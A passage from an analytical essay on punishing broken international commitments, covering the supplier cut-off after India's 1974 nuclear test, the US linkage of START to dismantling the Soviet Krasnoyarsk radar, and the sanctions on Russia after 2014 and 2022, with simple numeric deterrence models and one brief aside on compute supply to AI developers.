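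There is no comparable measure for the programme as a whole, because nobody knows how many reactors India would have bought or built without the cutoff. In the 1980s India planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it reached less than a third of that. Management problems and a lack of money contributed to the shortfall. India also has little good uranium ore, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half their capacity because they were short of fuel.

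The penalty also encouraged India to become self-sufficient. Its engineers copied and adapted the Canadian designs they already had. By 2012, 18 of India's 20 power reactors used heavy-water technology, according to an official Canadian announcement in Amritt's *Canadian Prime Minister strikes nuclear cooperation agreement with India*. CIRUS kept running throughout the embargo, and India built a larger plutonium-producing reactor, Dhruva, which started up in 1985.

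### More tests, and an exemption

India exploded five more devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and this time said openly that they were weapons. The United States cut off most aid, banned arms sales and opposed international loans to India, and Japan froze new lending. The UN Security Council condemned the tests, along with those Pakistan conducted two weeks later. But Russia signed a deal in June to build two large reactors in India, and the United States began to ease its sanctions before the end of the year. President George W. Bush lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001.

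India had not signed a treaty banning these tests, so the sanctions of 1998 mainly punished it for building weapons. They are weak evidence of the penalty for breaking a promise, but they do show that governments were willing to forgive India much faster than after its 1974 test.

On 18 July 2005 Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would restore civil nuclear cooperation. Huntley (2005), in *Nuclear Cooperation with India*, records that Britain and France soon followed, and that on 26 September Canada sought closer ties but did not yet lift its restrictions. Bush needed Congress to amend American law, and he needed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception to its rule on full-scope safeguards. The group agreed on 6 September 2008, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for stricter conditions.

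India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards, repeated its voluntary promise not to test again, and said it would close CIRUS in 2010. It kept its weapons, and inspectors still had no access to the reactors it left outside the agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *Enhancing India's Role in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* notes that India could keep its nuclear deterrent and obtain civilian technology and fuel.

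On 27 June 2010, Canada signed a new nuclear agreement with India that covered reactors and uranium. Negotiators needed more than two years to settle how it would work. NDTV (2012) reported that by then Canada was competing with Australia for Indian uranium orders. In 2015 the Canadian company Cameco won a five-year contract to supply India.

India could buy from Canada again, but on much stricter terms than in 1956. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which regulates the exports, says that Canadians have not forgotten 1974 and that IAEA inspectors will physically check that India uses Canadian supplies peacefully. This resembles Narang and LeVeck's finding that unreliable states still find allies but have to accept more safeguards. The stricter terms are only weak evidence of lasting distrust, though, because by 2010 Canada would have demanded inspections from almost any buyer.

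### Did the penalties fail?

If the penalties were meant to make India give up nuclear explosives, they failed. By 2026 India had about 190 warheads. The penalties may have slowed it, though. India did not test again for 24 years, and its government made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s. In late 1995 American satellites detected preparations for another test, and the Indian government called it off after Washington privately warned of the consequences. Indian leaders had other reasons for caution, including the cost of an arsenal and the fear of provoking Pakistan, so pressure from the suppliers doesn't explain the whole pause.

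The exemption could also have weakened deterrence elsewhere by showing that a country can keep the bomb and regain its suppliers after 34 years. In the earlier worked example, though, ending the yearly loss after 34 years lowers its total only from 12 to 11.99, because a government that values each year at 0.8 of the one before gives little weight to the distant future. Even for a more patient government, which values each year at 0.95 of the one before, the total falls only from 57 to 47.

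Deterrence would weaken if governments expected to be forgiven quickly. If the impatient government expects its suppliers back after five years, its loss drops to about 8. The 1998 sanctions set a worse precedent here than the 2008 exemption, because most of them ended in little more than three years.

Few other countries could expect the same treatment. Bush wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and reactor companies wanted to sell there. Pakistan asked for a similar deal, and the United States refused. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a large and strategically useful country will be forgiven.

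### The next buyers

The better argument for the penalties is that they made it harder for other countries to follow India's example. After the test, Canada and the United States threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from important states that had not ratified the NPT. Italy and South Korea ratified it in 1975, and Japan in 1976.

South Korea had begun a secret weapons programme and was arranging to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It also wanted a Canadian power reactor, American loans for another reactor and continued American military protection. Canada delayed the reactor sale, and the United States warned that buying the plant would endanger the loans and the wider relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

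Taiwan had already bought a Canadian research reactor of the same type as CIRUS and started it up in 1973. When American officials found evidence of secret work on reprocessing, they demanded that Taiwan dismantle its facilities, and in 1977 it agreed. Taiwan depended on the United States for reactor fuel and weapons. But some secret work continued, and in 1988 Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to America.

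The South Korean and Taiwanese cases support the claim that India's test made suppliers stricter, but they don't show that a supply cut-off would have been enough on its own. Both countries faced a hostile neighbour and relied on American protection. India did not rely on American protection, and it had signed a friendship treaty with Moscow in 1971.

Pakistan is the main evidence on the other side. France abandoned its sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan under American pressure, and Canada stopped supplying fuel for the country's power reactor. But Pakistan was also pursuing uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. The engineer A. Q. Khan had obtained centrifuge designs from the European enrichment company URENCO, and he bought many of the parts from its suppliers in Europe.

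Most of these parts had ordinary industrial uses, so the 1975 list did not cover them. Stewart found that Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which control the speed of electric motors and can drive centrifuges. The suppliers' group had stopped meeting, so British officials had to approach other governments one by one. The new rules had made India's route to the bomb harder, but Pakistan took a different route and had working centrifuges by 1978.

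### When a supplier cut-off works

A cut-off hurts most when only a few suppliers sell something the buyer can't easily replace, such as reactor fuel or, for an AI developer, chips and cloud computing. South Korea could not build a reprocessing plant quickly on its own, and few countries would sell it one. India could replace Canadian engineers with its own, though slowly. It had more trouble replacing uranium, because engineering could not make up for a lack of domestic deposits.

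The suppliers must also agree, and keep agreeing when they have other reasons to help the buyer. The Soviet Union filled part of the gap Canada left, France supplied fuel for Tarapur, and Russia sold India reactors in 1998. Hibbs (2017) argues that the Nuclear Suppliers Group kept great-power rivalry out of its work for its first twenty years, and that India was the main reason it later failed. According to Biswas, by November 2010 the United States supported full membership for India in the group, which had formed because of India's test. Members considered the question in Seoul in June 2016 but could not agree, with China leading the opposition.

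Timing mattered as much as the number of suppliers. France had not yet delivered South Korea's plant when the United States objected, so losing the sale cut off South Korea's route to plutonium. Canada had handed over the CIRUS reactor fourteen years before India's test, so it could refuse further help but not take the reactor back.

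## The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989: a violation is admitted to unlock the next treaty

In July 1983 American analysts studying satellite photographs found an enormous radar under construction in Siberia. They caught this violation before the radar was finished, whereas Canada could prove what India had done with its reactor only after India exploded a device. The United States later refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to tear it down and publicly admitted that it had broken an arms control treaty, which governments very rarely do.

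### A rule about where radars could stand

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each government feared that a rival with a nationwide defence might risk striking first, hoping to shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation.

Such a defence needs large radars to track incoming warheads and guide interceptors towards them. These radars take years to build and are too big to hide, so the negotiators restricted them to give each country years of warning if the other began to build a forbidden defence. In September 1988 George Shultz, the American secretary of state, called the restriction "a sort of insurance policy", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on his talks with the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

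Both countries also needed large radars to warn them of an attack. *Briefing Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President*, by Shultz's advisers Nitze and Timbie, quotes the relevant rule, Article VI(b), which allowed each country new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A coastal radar facing the sea detects missiles early, but most of the country lies behind it, so it can't follow warheads down to inland targets. A radar in the interior facing across the country might do both.

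The Soviet radar stood near Yeniseysk, north of Krasnoyarsk. A 1985 newspaper article, *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, put it about 600 miles inside the border. It faced north-east across eastern Siberia, so both its position and its direction broke the rule.

The Soviet Union relied on an exception in the treaty that allowed large radars anywhere if they tracked objects in outer space. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, writes that Soviet officials hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-tracking one. The radar would certainly have tracked satellites, but it was of the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, on the country's northern and southern edges. The negotiators had not agreed in 1972 on how to tell the two kinds apart. The American diplomat Ifft (1988),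 in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, thought this omission had given the Soviets their "cover story".

### What satellites could show

The Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979, but American analysts did not identify it until July 1983, according to a declassified CIA report. The treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other's territory, so each relied on its own satellites. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites still revealed the radar well before it could operate. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* gave 1987 as the year it was expected to start operating.

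The photographs showed the radar's location, direction and design, but not its purpose. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argued in 1984 that the dispute was about intent and that the US government could prove few if any of the violations it alleged. The government's evidence on this radar was stronger than FAS suggested, because CIA analysts could compare the building with four other radars of the same type. The Soviet explanation could be true only if this one had a different purpose from the other four.

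Washington first raised the matter privately, in the commission the treaty had set up for such questions. In January 1984 the White House published a report accusing the Soviet Union of several arms control violations, and the radar drew the most attention. The next year's report said the radar violation "goes to the heart of the ABM Treaty". In 1987 the House of Representatives unanimously endorsed the finding that the radar was a violation.

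Americans disagreed about why the Soviet Union had built the radar. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) cites a secret report of June 1986 in which the CIA judged that the radar would close a gap in early-warning coverage, and that the Soviets had chosen the site because it was near transport and would save money. Others suspected that the Soviet Union was already preparing a nationwide defence. In 1988 twenty senators pointed out that putting the radar so far inland had reduced warning time by at least six minutes, and they concluded that it must be meant to direct interceptors. The radar broke Article VI(b) on either account, so the United States did not have to settle the motive before demanding a remedy.

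In September 1987 Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who favoured more openness, won permission to show the site to members of Congress. The visitors spent four hours there and took more than 1,000 photographs. They then announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*. They may have meant that the treaty banned deploying such a radar and that this one was unfinished. Shultz said the visit had only confirmed what Washington already knew, and the administration did not change its demand.

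### Something to withhold

In July 1988 President Reagan's advisers debated whether to declare the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend the treaty. National security adviser Colin Powell reported in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty. The government also had no specific military response it wanted to make. Some officials warned that a declaration followed by no action would look weak. Suspending the treaty would have freed the Soviet Union to build more radars wherever it liked.

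But the United States could withhold the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two governments were negotiating to make deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. Soviet sources published by the National Security Archive show that by 1988 Soviet leaders were ready for very quick progress on it. The two governments ended a review of the ABM Treaty on 31 August without agreement, and the United States declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" while the radar stood, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported.

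Linkage means making a new agreement conditional on the repair of an earlier breach. Suppose that START is worth 8 to the Soviet Union and the radar is worth 3. If the United States will sign anyway, the Soviet Union can keep the radar and get the treaty, for a total of 11. If the United States refuses to sign until the radar is dismantled, the Soviet Union must choose between the two, and it will give up the radar. Linkage therefore works only if the violator values the new agreement more than what it gains from the breach.

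The breaker also has to believe that the refusal will hold. If START is worth 5 to the United States, Washington loses 5 for as long as it holds out, and Moscow may decide to wait. Over lunch in Geneva on 8 September, the Soviet negotiator Yuri Roslyakov suggested to Ifft that it might be better to settle the matter with the next administration. Ifft reported that Soviet officials could not see why Reagan would spoil good relations in his last months over such an old issue. They had some reason to doubt the refusal, since the United States had signed and ratified a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles while the radar was still standing.

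Ifft had good reason to warn Roslyakov that waiting could be a mistake, because twenty senators had just signed a letter demanding a tougher line on the radar, and thirty-four can block a treaty. Reagan's staff also passed the policy on to President-elect George H. W. Bush. A November 1988 briefing paper for Bush, quoted by the Office of the Historian, states that the United States would conclude no further strategic arms agreement while the violation remained unresolved.

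American officials also had to define what would count as correcting the violation. Nitze and Timbie proposed that the site must have no early-warning capability left, and that rebuilding the radar must take as long as the 1972 negotiators had assumed building one would take. To meet both conditions, the Soviets would have to destroy the transmitter antenna, the receiver antenna and the two buildings that held them. They could keep the power supply and perhaps some other structures. The United States could check by satellite whether the buildings were gone, but it would have had to keep trusting a Soviet promise to use them only for science.

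### Greenland and England

Soviet officials objected in turn to the United States replacing its old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large modern ones of the type the treaty restricted. Neither place is on the edge of American territory. Washington replied that both stations had existed in 1972 and that the treaty allowed their modernisation.

Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet arms control official, objected that none of the radars there in 1972 were of the restricted type. He said the United States could legally have built the new ones in Connecticut. His argument had some merit, because replacing an old radar with a far more powerful one of a different design is hard to distinguish from deploying a new radar.

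Shevardnadze offered to drop the complaint about Thule if Soviet experts could visit and found no violation. Shultz answered that "what you see is not as important as what we say". The answer sounds arrogant, but a visit would have settled little, because the two men mostly agreed about what was there and disagreed about what the treaty allowed. The American radars did less harm to the treaty's purpose than Krasnoyarsk did, because a radar in Greenland or England can't guide interceptors over the American interior.

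The countercharges did not weaken the American demand, but Russian resentment lasted. Years later, a Russian general called it "especially outrageous" that the United States was operating a radar in northern Norway after making Moscow give up the one in Siberia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty*.

### Moscow lowers its price

On 23 October 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantling. A month later six senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, the head of the KGB and Shevardnadze, sent the leadership their advice in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They suggested mothballing the radar if the United States did the same at Thule and Fylingdales.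 As a last resort, they suggested dismantling the equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

That promise would have been valuable to Moscow. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme for missile defences, some of them in space, and the United States could not have deployed them without leaving the treaty or changing it. The Soviet officials were trying to give up an illegal radar in exchange for a limit on American plans.

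In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the radar without mentioning the American radars. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that the offer seemed to be a response to the American debate over declaring a material breach. But Moscow still wanted a commitment on the ABM Treaty. Ifft told Roslyakov that the United States could not appear to reward the Soviet Union for correcting a violation.

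In September Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze pressed the idea on Shultz "with some emotion", asking why anyone would destroy expensive equipment that scientists could use. Shultz would accept a research centre there only if no part of the radar remained. According to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev told Reagan and Bush over lunch in New York in December that he had handed the installation to the scientists, and he confirmed that he had used the word "dismantle" in a speech. Five days later Reagan's staff told Bush that they saw nothing new in the Soviet position.

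Gorbachev dropped the remaining conditions in a letter to Bush in September 1989, and Shevardnadze confirmed the decision to the new secretary of state, James Baker, at a meeting in Wyoming on 22 and 23 September. Both governments had been holding up START to get something else, and the Soviet Union gave way first. FAS's *START-1*, a chronology of the negotiations, records that in Wyoming the Soviet Union also dropped its demand for an agreement on missile defence as a condition of concluding START. It now warned only that it might leave START if the United States broke the ABM Treaty.

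On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the ABM Treaty. He also acknowledged that it had made Washington wary of signing further agreements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). Demolition did not visibly begin until the following May, according to the newspaper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990), which described it as an attempt to clear the way for START. Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991, after settling many other disputes about it.

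### What the leaders knew

Shevardnadze told the parliament that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about the radar. Hoffman calls this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 advice. Shevardnadze and his colleagues did not say outright there that the radar was illegal, and they put "violations" in quotation marks. But after discussing how to trade the radar away, they dismissed "all other" American accusations as untrue, which suggests they knew the accusation about the radar was different.

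Almost a year earlier, on 24 December 1986, Vitaly Katayev had made a plainer statement. Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, wrote a note for his superiors about American charges against the Soviet Union. In a translation from the National Security Archive, he writes that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faces inwards. He adds that the Americans dispute the numerous explanations they have heard about tracking objects in space. Construction of the radar continued for another ten months after the note.

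The decision of 1979 is harder to reconstruct. If Podvig is right that officials planned to call the radar a space-tracking station, they must have seen the legal problem and thought the label would be enough. Roslyakov told Ifft that the radar was "a stupid mistake" and that the people responsible were dead. He also said that Gorbachev was not to blame and that Moscow could not accept a solution that humiliated him. But Gorbachev was responsible for continuing the work after he took power in 1985, and for repeating the cover story.

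### Pressure or Gorbachev?

Perhaps Gorbachev would have scrapped the radar even without American complaints, which had achieved nothing under his predecessors. He was also reversing other Soviet policies without being forced to. In December 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of half a million troops, and Shevardnadze condemned the invasion of Afghanistan in the same speech in which he admitted the radar violation.

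The earlier failures are weak evidence about whether linkage works, though, because the United States was not yet using it. The Soviet Union walked out of the strategic arms talks in December 1983, five months after the radar was discovered, and did not return until 1985, so Washington had no treaty to withhold in between. The previous Soviet leaders had resisted condemnation, which Khrushchev had also ignored in 1961.

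Gorbachev's own conduct is also evidence that he needed pressure. He kept the radar for more than four years and tried to trade it for one concession after another. His government dropped each condition only after the United States refused it.

The Soviet Union was also violating the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which it had joined. It was secretly developing these weapons on a huge scale in laboratories whose purpose could not be established by satellite. Western governments suspected a programme but learned its true size only after a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989, the month of Shevardnadze's speech. Gorbachev's government still denied the programme, even though the same leaders, with the same policy of openness, admitted the radar violation, which the Americans could photograph. Gorbachev's reforms may have been necessary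 for the radar admission, but they were clearly not enough to produce it on their own.

He had other reasons to give up the radar. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that the admission removed an argument for SDI, since Reagan's officials had cited Soviet violations to justify American missile defences. But *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig's later study of Soviet documents, finds that SDI was not decisive in advancing the arms control negotiations, so it probably doesn't explain the concession by itself.

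The radar was also of fairly little use to the Soviet armed forces. Podvig notes in his earlier study that only missiles from American submarines in the Pacific could have used the gap it was meant to close, and these were unsuitable for a disarming first strike. Gorbachev did lose some support at home by giving it up. In letters from January 1991, available in translation from The Black Vault, Soviet citizens complained about the demolition, and one wrote of "turncoats" who did not care about the country's security. Still, Gorbachev wanted START, and his choice was much easier than the one Khrushchev had faced over nuclear tests that his generals considered essential.

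Linkage could not have deterred the original decision. In 1979 the START talks had not begun, so nobody in Moscow could have known that the radar's location would one day hold up a treaty the country badly wanted. The planners knew immediately how much money they would save, but the diplomatic consequences fell on their successors ten years later. A standing policy of linkage might deter such decisions in future, but only among governments that expect to want another agreement.

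The repair outlasted the Soviet Union, but the ABM Treaty it was meant to protect ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew after giving the required notice. By 2014 Russia had almost finished a new early-warning radar near Yeniseysk, as satellite images in *Voronezh-DM radar in Yeniseysk* (2014) show, and the radar was in operation by 2026. Russia could legally build it there because the treaty was no longer in force.

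## Ukraine, 2014 and 2022: heavy costs that did not stop the breach

In December 1994 Russia signed a promise to respect Ukraine's borders. It seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Russia kept fighting after it lost the use of about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and most of its European gas market. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had scrapped the Krasnoyarsk radar to get one treaty.

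### What Russia signed

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal (Polskie Radio, 2025). About 1,900 of the warheads were for long-range missiles and bombers. Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine couldn't readily have fired the weapons, though its engineers might eventually have taken control of them. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling and to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. The last warheads left in 1996. In return, Ukraine got American aid, fuel for its power reactors, and the Budapest Memorandum.

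Ukraine had asked for guarantees like those of a military alliance, but Euromaidan Press (2014) notes that none of the nuclear powers was prepared to give them. In the *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994), Russia, the United States and Britain reaffirmed that they would respect Ukraine's "existing borders" and would not threaten or use force against it. They also promised not to use economic coercion to make Ukraine serve their interests. If Ukraine suffered or was threatened with aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used", they would seek immediate action by the UN Security Council. The four governments would consult if anyone questioned whether these commitments were being kept.

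The Memorandum set no penalty for breaking it and did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Even the promise to go to the Security Council was of little use against Russia, which has a veto there. When Ukraine called for consultations in March 2014, the American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, refused to join them.

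Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether the Memorandum is legally binding. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* argues that the signatories never regarded it as binding, since it needed no ratification and has no mechanism to trigger assistance. But the legal scholar Grant cites a joint letter that sent the text to the UN two days after the signing. The UN has also published the text in its treaty series, which lists it as entering into force on the day of signature. Publication doesn't settle the question either, because Ukraine registered the text only in October 2014.

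The dispute matters less than it seems for judging Russia's conduct in 2014, because the UN Charter already prohibited the use of force and Russia had also promised to respect Ukraine's borders in a 1997 friendship treaty. Both parliaments ratified that treaty, and it stayed in force until March 2019.

### Russia's defence and the answer to it

Protesters in Kyiv drove President Viktor Yanukovych from power in February 2014. Russian President Vladimir Putin argued the following month that if this was a revolution, a new state had arisen in Ukraine, and Russia had signed nothing with it. The Russian foreign ministry added that Russia had never promised to force the people of Crimea to stay in Ukraine. It also accused Western governments of economic coercion for threatening Yanukovych's officials with sanctions. Lavrov later claimed that Russia's only obligation under the Memorandum was not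 to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine.

Lavrov's claim is wrong, because the promises about borders and force are separate from the promise about nuclear weapons. Putin's argument would let any government escape its promises to a neighbour that had a revolution. Russia did not apply this argument consistently either. In spring 2014 it formally cancelled its agreements with Ukraine on the Sevastopol naval base, which it would not have needed to do if they had lapsed with the old government.

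The argument about Crimea's voters is weak too. Russian soldiers without insignia had seized the region's parliament more than two weeks before the referendum. Putin at first denied that such soldiers were Russian, then admitted in April that they were. Even a fair vote would not have entitled Russia to annex part of a country whose borders it had promised to respect.

In 2022 Russia claimed to be acting in self-defence and stopping a genocide in the Donbas, Ukraine's easternmost region. That March the International Court of Justice said it had no evidence of a genocide. It voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operation, but Russia ignored the order.

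### 2014: penalties that Russia could absorb

The Security Council voted on 15 March 2014, the day before Crimea's referendum, on a draft resolution urging states not to recognise the result. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Text* (2014) records 13 votes in favour, a Russian veto and an abstention by China. Britain's ambassador said Russia stood isolated, according to the UK government's *UK responds to Russia's Security Council veto on Ukraine resolution*. Twelve days later, the General Assembly declared the referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, so almost half of the UN's members did not support the resolution.

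The other members of the G8, a club of large industrial democracies plus Russia, cancelled a summit in Sochi and met without Putin. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, took away the Russian delegates' voting rights. Russia later stopped paying its dues, and in June 2019, while Russia still held Crimea, the assembly voted 118 to 62 to restore those rights.

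Western sanctions began with travel bans and asset freezes on individuals. In July 2014 a missile fired from territory held by Russian-backed fighters shot down a Malaysian airliner, killing all 298 people on board. The United States and the EU then imposed tougher sanctions, restricting long-term lending to Russian state banks, arms sales, and exports of technology for difficult oil projects. In 2015 EU leaders said they would lift the economic sanctions only after full implementation of the Minsk agreements, which were supposed to end the fighting in the Donbas but were never fully carried out.

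Russia's economy shrank by about 2% in 2015, but the price of oil had also halved. The IMF later estimated that sanctions had reduced growth by only about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2014 and 2018. Western governments had not sanctioned Russia's central bank or its gas exports. In 2015 several European companies agreed to help Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, build another pipeline to Germany. By 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports.

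### What Moscow expected in 2022

Western governments gave more warning before the 2022 invasion than Eisenhower had given Eden over Suez. For months, American officials published intelligence about Russia's invasion plans. In December 2021 President Joe Biden threatened Putin with economic measures stronger than those of 2014, and the G7 warned of "massive consequences and severe cost". Biden also said publicly that he did not intend to send American troops to fight in Ukraine.

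Biden's national security adviser said in February 2022 that sanctions were meant to deter, so they had to wait until Putin moved. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, wanted some of them imposed at once. A month into the war, Biden contradicted his own officials, telling reporters that he had never said sanctions would deter Putin and that "sanctions never deter".

Moscow seems to have underestimated the penalty. No Western government had publicly threatened to freeze the central bank's reserves, and Lavrov said in March 2022 that nobody predicting the sanctions could have imagined such a freeze. Russia had about $640 billion in reserves. It had cut its dollar holdings sharply since 2018 but kept large sums in euros and the currencies of other countries that joined the freeze. If it had expected to lose half of its reserves, it would probably have moved more of them beforehand, though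 few other markets could have absorbed so much money.

The mild response to the 2014 breach may help explain the mistake. Europe had kept buying Russian gas, and the Council of Europe had relented while Russia still held Crimea. But Russia had spent years preparing for sanctions, so its leaders can't have expected to escape them entirely.

Russia's leaders may have thought that restraint would bring little relief. Six days before the invasion, Putin said the West would find a reason for new sanctions whatever Russia did. A threat deters only if its target believes it can avoid the penalty by holding back. Suppose invading is worth 8 to Russia, and it expects sanctions to cost it 10 if it invades and 4 if it does not. Invading then adds only 6 to its losses, so the threat fails even though the full penalty exceeds the gain.

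Russia's misjudgement of Ukraine may have been more important. Russian troops drove towards Kyiv as if they expected the government to fall within days. Crimea had fallen almost without a fight, and a quick victory in 2022 might have left Western governments with little to do except protest. Historians have no Kremlin minutes like those from Washington in 1956, so they can't yet say how much sanctions mattered to Putin's decision.

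### 2022: the heavier response

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began. Eleven members voted for it, while China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The Council then called the General Assembly into emergency session. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw.

In April the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by a narrower vote of 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions. The Council of Europe had already expelled Russia, a day after Moscow gave notice that it was leaving. International football's governing bodies banned Russian teams.

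The freeze of the reserves was the largest financial penalty. Western governments also removed several big Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for cross-border payments, and banned exports of advanced electronics to Russia. In December 2022 the EU stopped most imports of Russian crude oil by sea, and the G7 barred its shippers and insurers from handling Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. However, most of the 141 governments that had voted against Russia imposed no sanctions.

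### A smaller recession than forecast

In April 2022 the IMF predicted that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year, and the World Bank predicted 11.2%. Russia's own central bank expected a fall of 8% to 10%. The first official estimate of the actual fall was 2.1%, and statisticians later revised it to less than 1.5%. The economy then grew by about 4% a year in 2023 and 2024, and by about 1% in 2025.

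The freeze hurt Russia less than a much smaller loss of reserves had hurt Britain in 1956, partly because Russia had no fixed exchange rate to defend. It let the rouble fall, raised interest rates to 20% and stopped people from moving money abroad. High energy prices also gave it a current account surplus of about $230 billion in 2022, not far short of the amount frozen.

The growth figures exaggerate how well Russians were living. Building a tank adds to economic output but does not raise household living standards, and Ukraine may destroy the tank within weeks. Still, the forecasters had expected the sanctions to disrupt production much more than they did.

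New customers replaced much of the lost trade. Russia's trade with China rose from $147 billion in 2021 to about $240 billion in 2023. In December 2023 Alexander Novak, Russia's deputy prime minister, said that Europe's share of Russian oil exports had dropped from 40–45% to 4–5%. He put China's share at 45–50% and India's at 40%, up from almost nothing two years earlier. Buyers demanded large discounts at first, so Russia earned less from each barrel.

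Gas was harder to redirect than oil shipped by tanker, because Russia's main gas pipelines ran to Europe. Gazprom reported an annual loss for 2023, its first in more than twenty years. Sanctions account for only part of the damage, because Russia itself cut off much of the gas trade with Europe in 2022, hoping to weaken European support for Ukraine.

China and India had abstained in the March 2022 vote. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates voted against Russia but then became important routes for its trade, so condemning Russia did not reliably predict whether a country would stop trading with it.

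### Support falls away

The General Assembly's votes give a rough measure of how support for Ukraine changed.

| Date | What the resolution supported | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2014 | Ukraine's borders, after the Crimean referendum | 100 | 11 | 58 |
| 2 March 2022 | Russian withdrawal | 141 | 5 | 35 |
| 12 October 2022 | Rejection of Russia's claim to four more regions | 143 | 5 | 35 |
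| 23 February 2023 | Russian withdrawal and a lasting peace | 141 | 7 | 32 |
| 24 February 2025 | Ukraine's territorial integrity and a lasting peace | 93 | 18 | 65 |
| 24 February 2026 | An immediate ceasefire | 107 | 12 | 51 |

The sharpest drop followed Donald Trump's return to the American presidency in January 2025. The United States had supported the 2023 resolution, but in February 2025 it voted against a similar text from Ukraine and European countries and offered a rival text that called for peace without blaming Russia. According to UN Geneva (2025), members added European amendments to the American text by 60 votes to 18, with 81 abstentions, and the United States then abstained on its own resolution. The Security Council adopted the original American wording later that day.

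A year later the United States tried to remove the references to sovereignty and territorial integrity from Ukraine's resolution. Only 11 countries supported the change and 69 opposed it, according to Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine's peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026). The United States abstained on the final text. RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials had hoped for just over 90 votes, so they were pleased with 107. Some of the recovery may reflect the milder demand. The United Nations' *General Assembly Marks 'Grim' Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026) describes a resolution centred on a ceasefire, which is easier to support than a Russian withdrawal.

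Brewster's point about changes of leader also applies to the countries that impose the punishment. Russia had the same president throughout, while an election changed the policy of its most powerful opponent, the United States.

European governments were more persistent. In December 2025 the EU made its freeze on the Russian reserves it held indefinite. Until then, all members had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. On 16 November 2026 the EU added 12 individuals and 101 entities to its sanctions list, including nearly 50 banks and financial institutions, according to Xinhua's *EU adds 113 individuals, entities to Russia sanctions list* (2026).

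A week later the European Commission proposed a 22nd package. Xinhua's *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia* (2026) reported that it would cut about 60 more banks off from SWIFT and add more than 70 ships to the list of tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of the restrictions. The EU was still finding many banks and ships to punish nearly five years into the war, which also shows how much the earlier packages had left untouched.

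Russia's isolation was easing elsewhere. Sports bodies were moving to readmit Russian athletes, although the new package would restrict Russian participation in European sport (Murdoch, 2026, *EU's new sanctions proposal takes aim at Russian war funding*). The United States had proposed that Europe resume buying Russian gas as part of a possible ceasefire, but the Commission refused (UA.News, 2026, *The EU has approved a new package of sanctions against Russia*).

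### No settlement by December 2026

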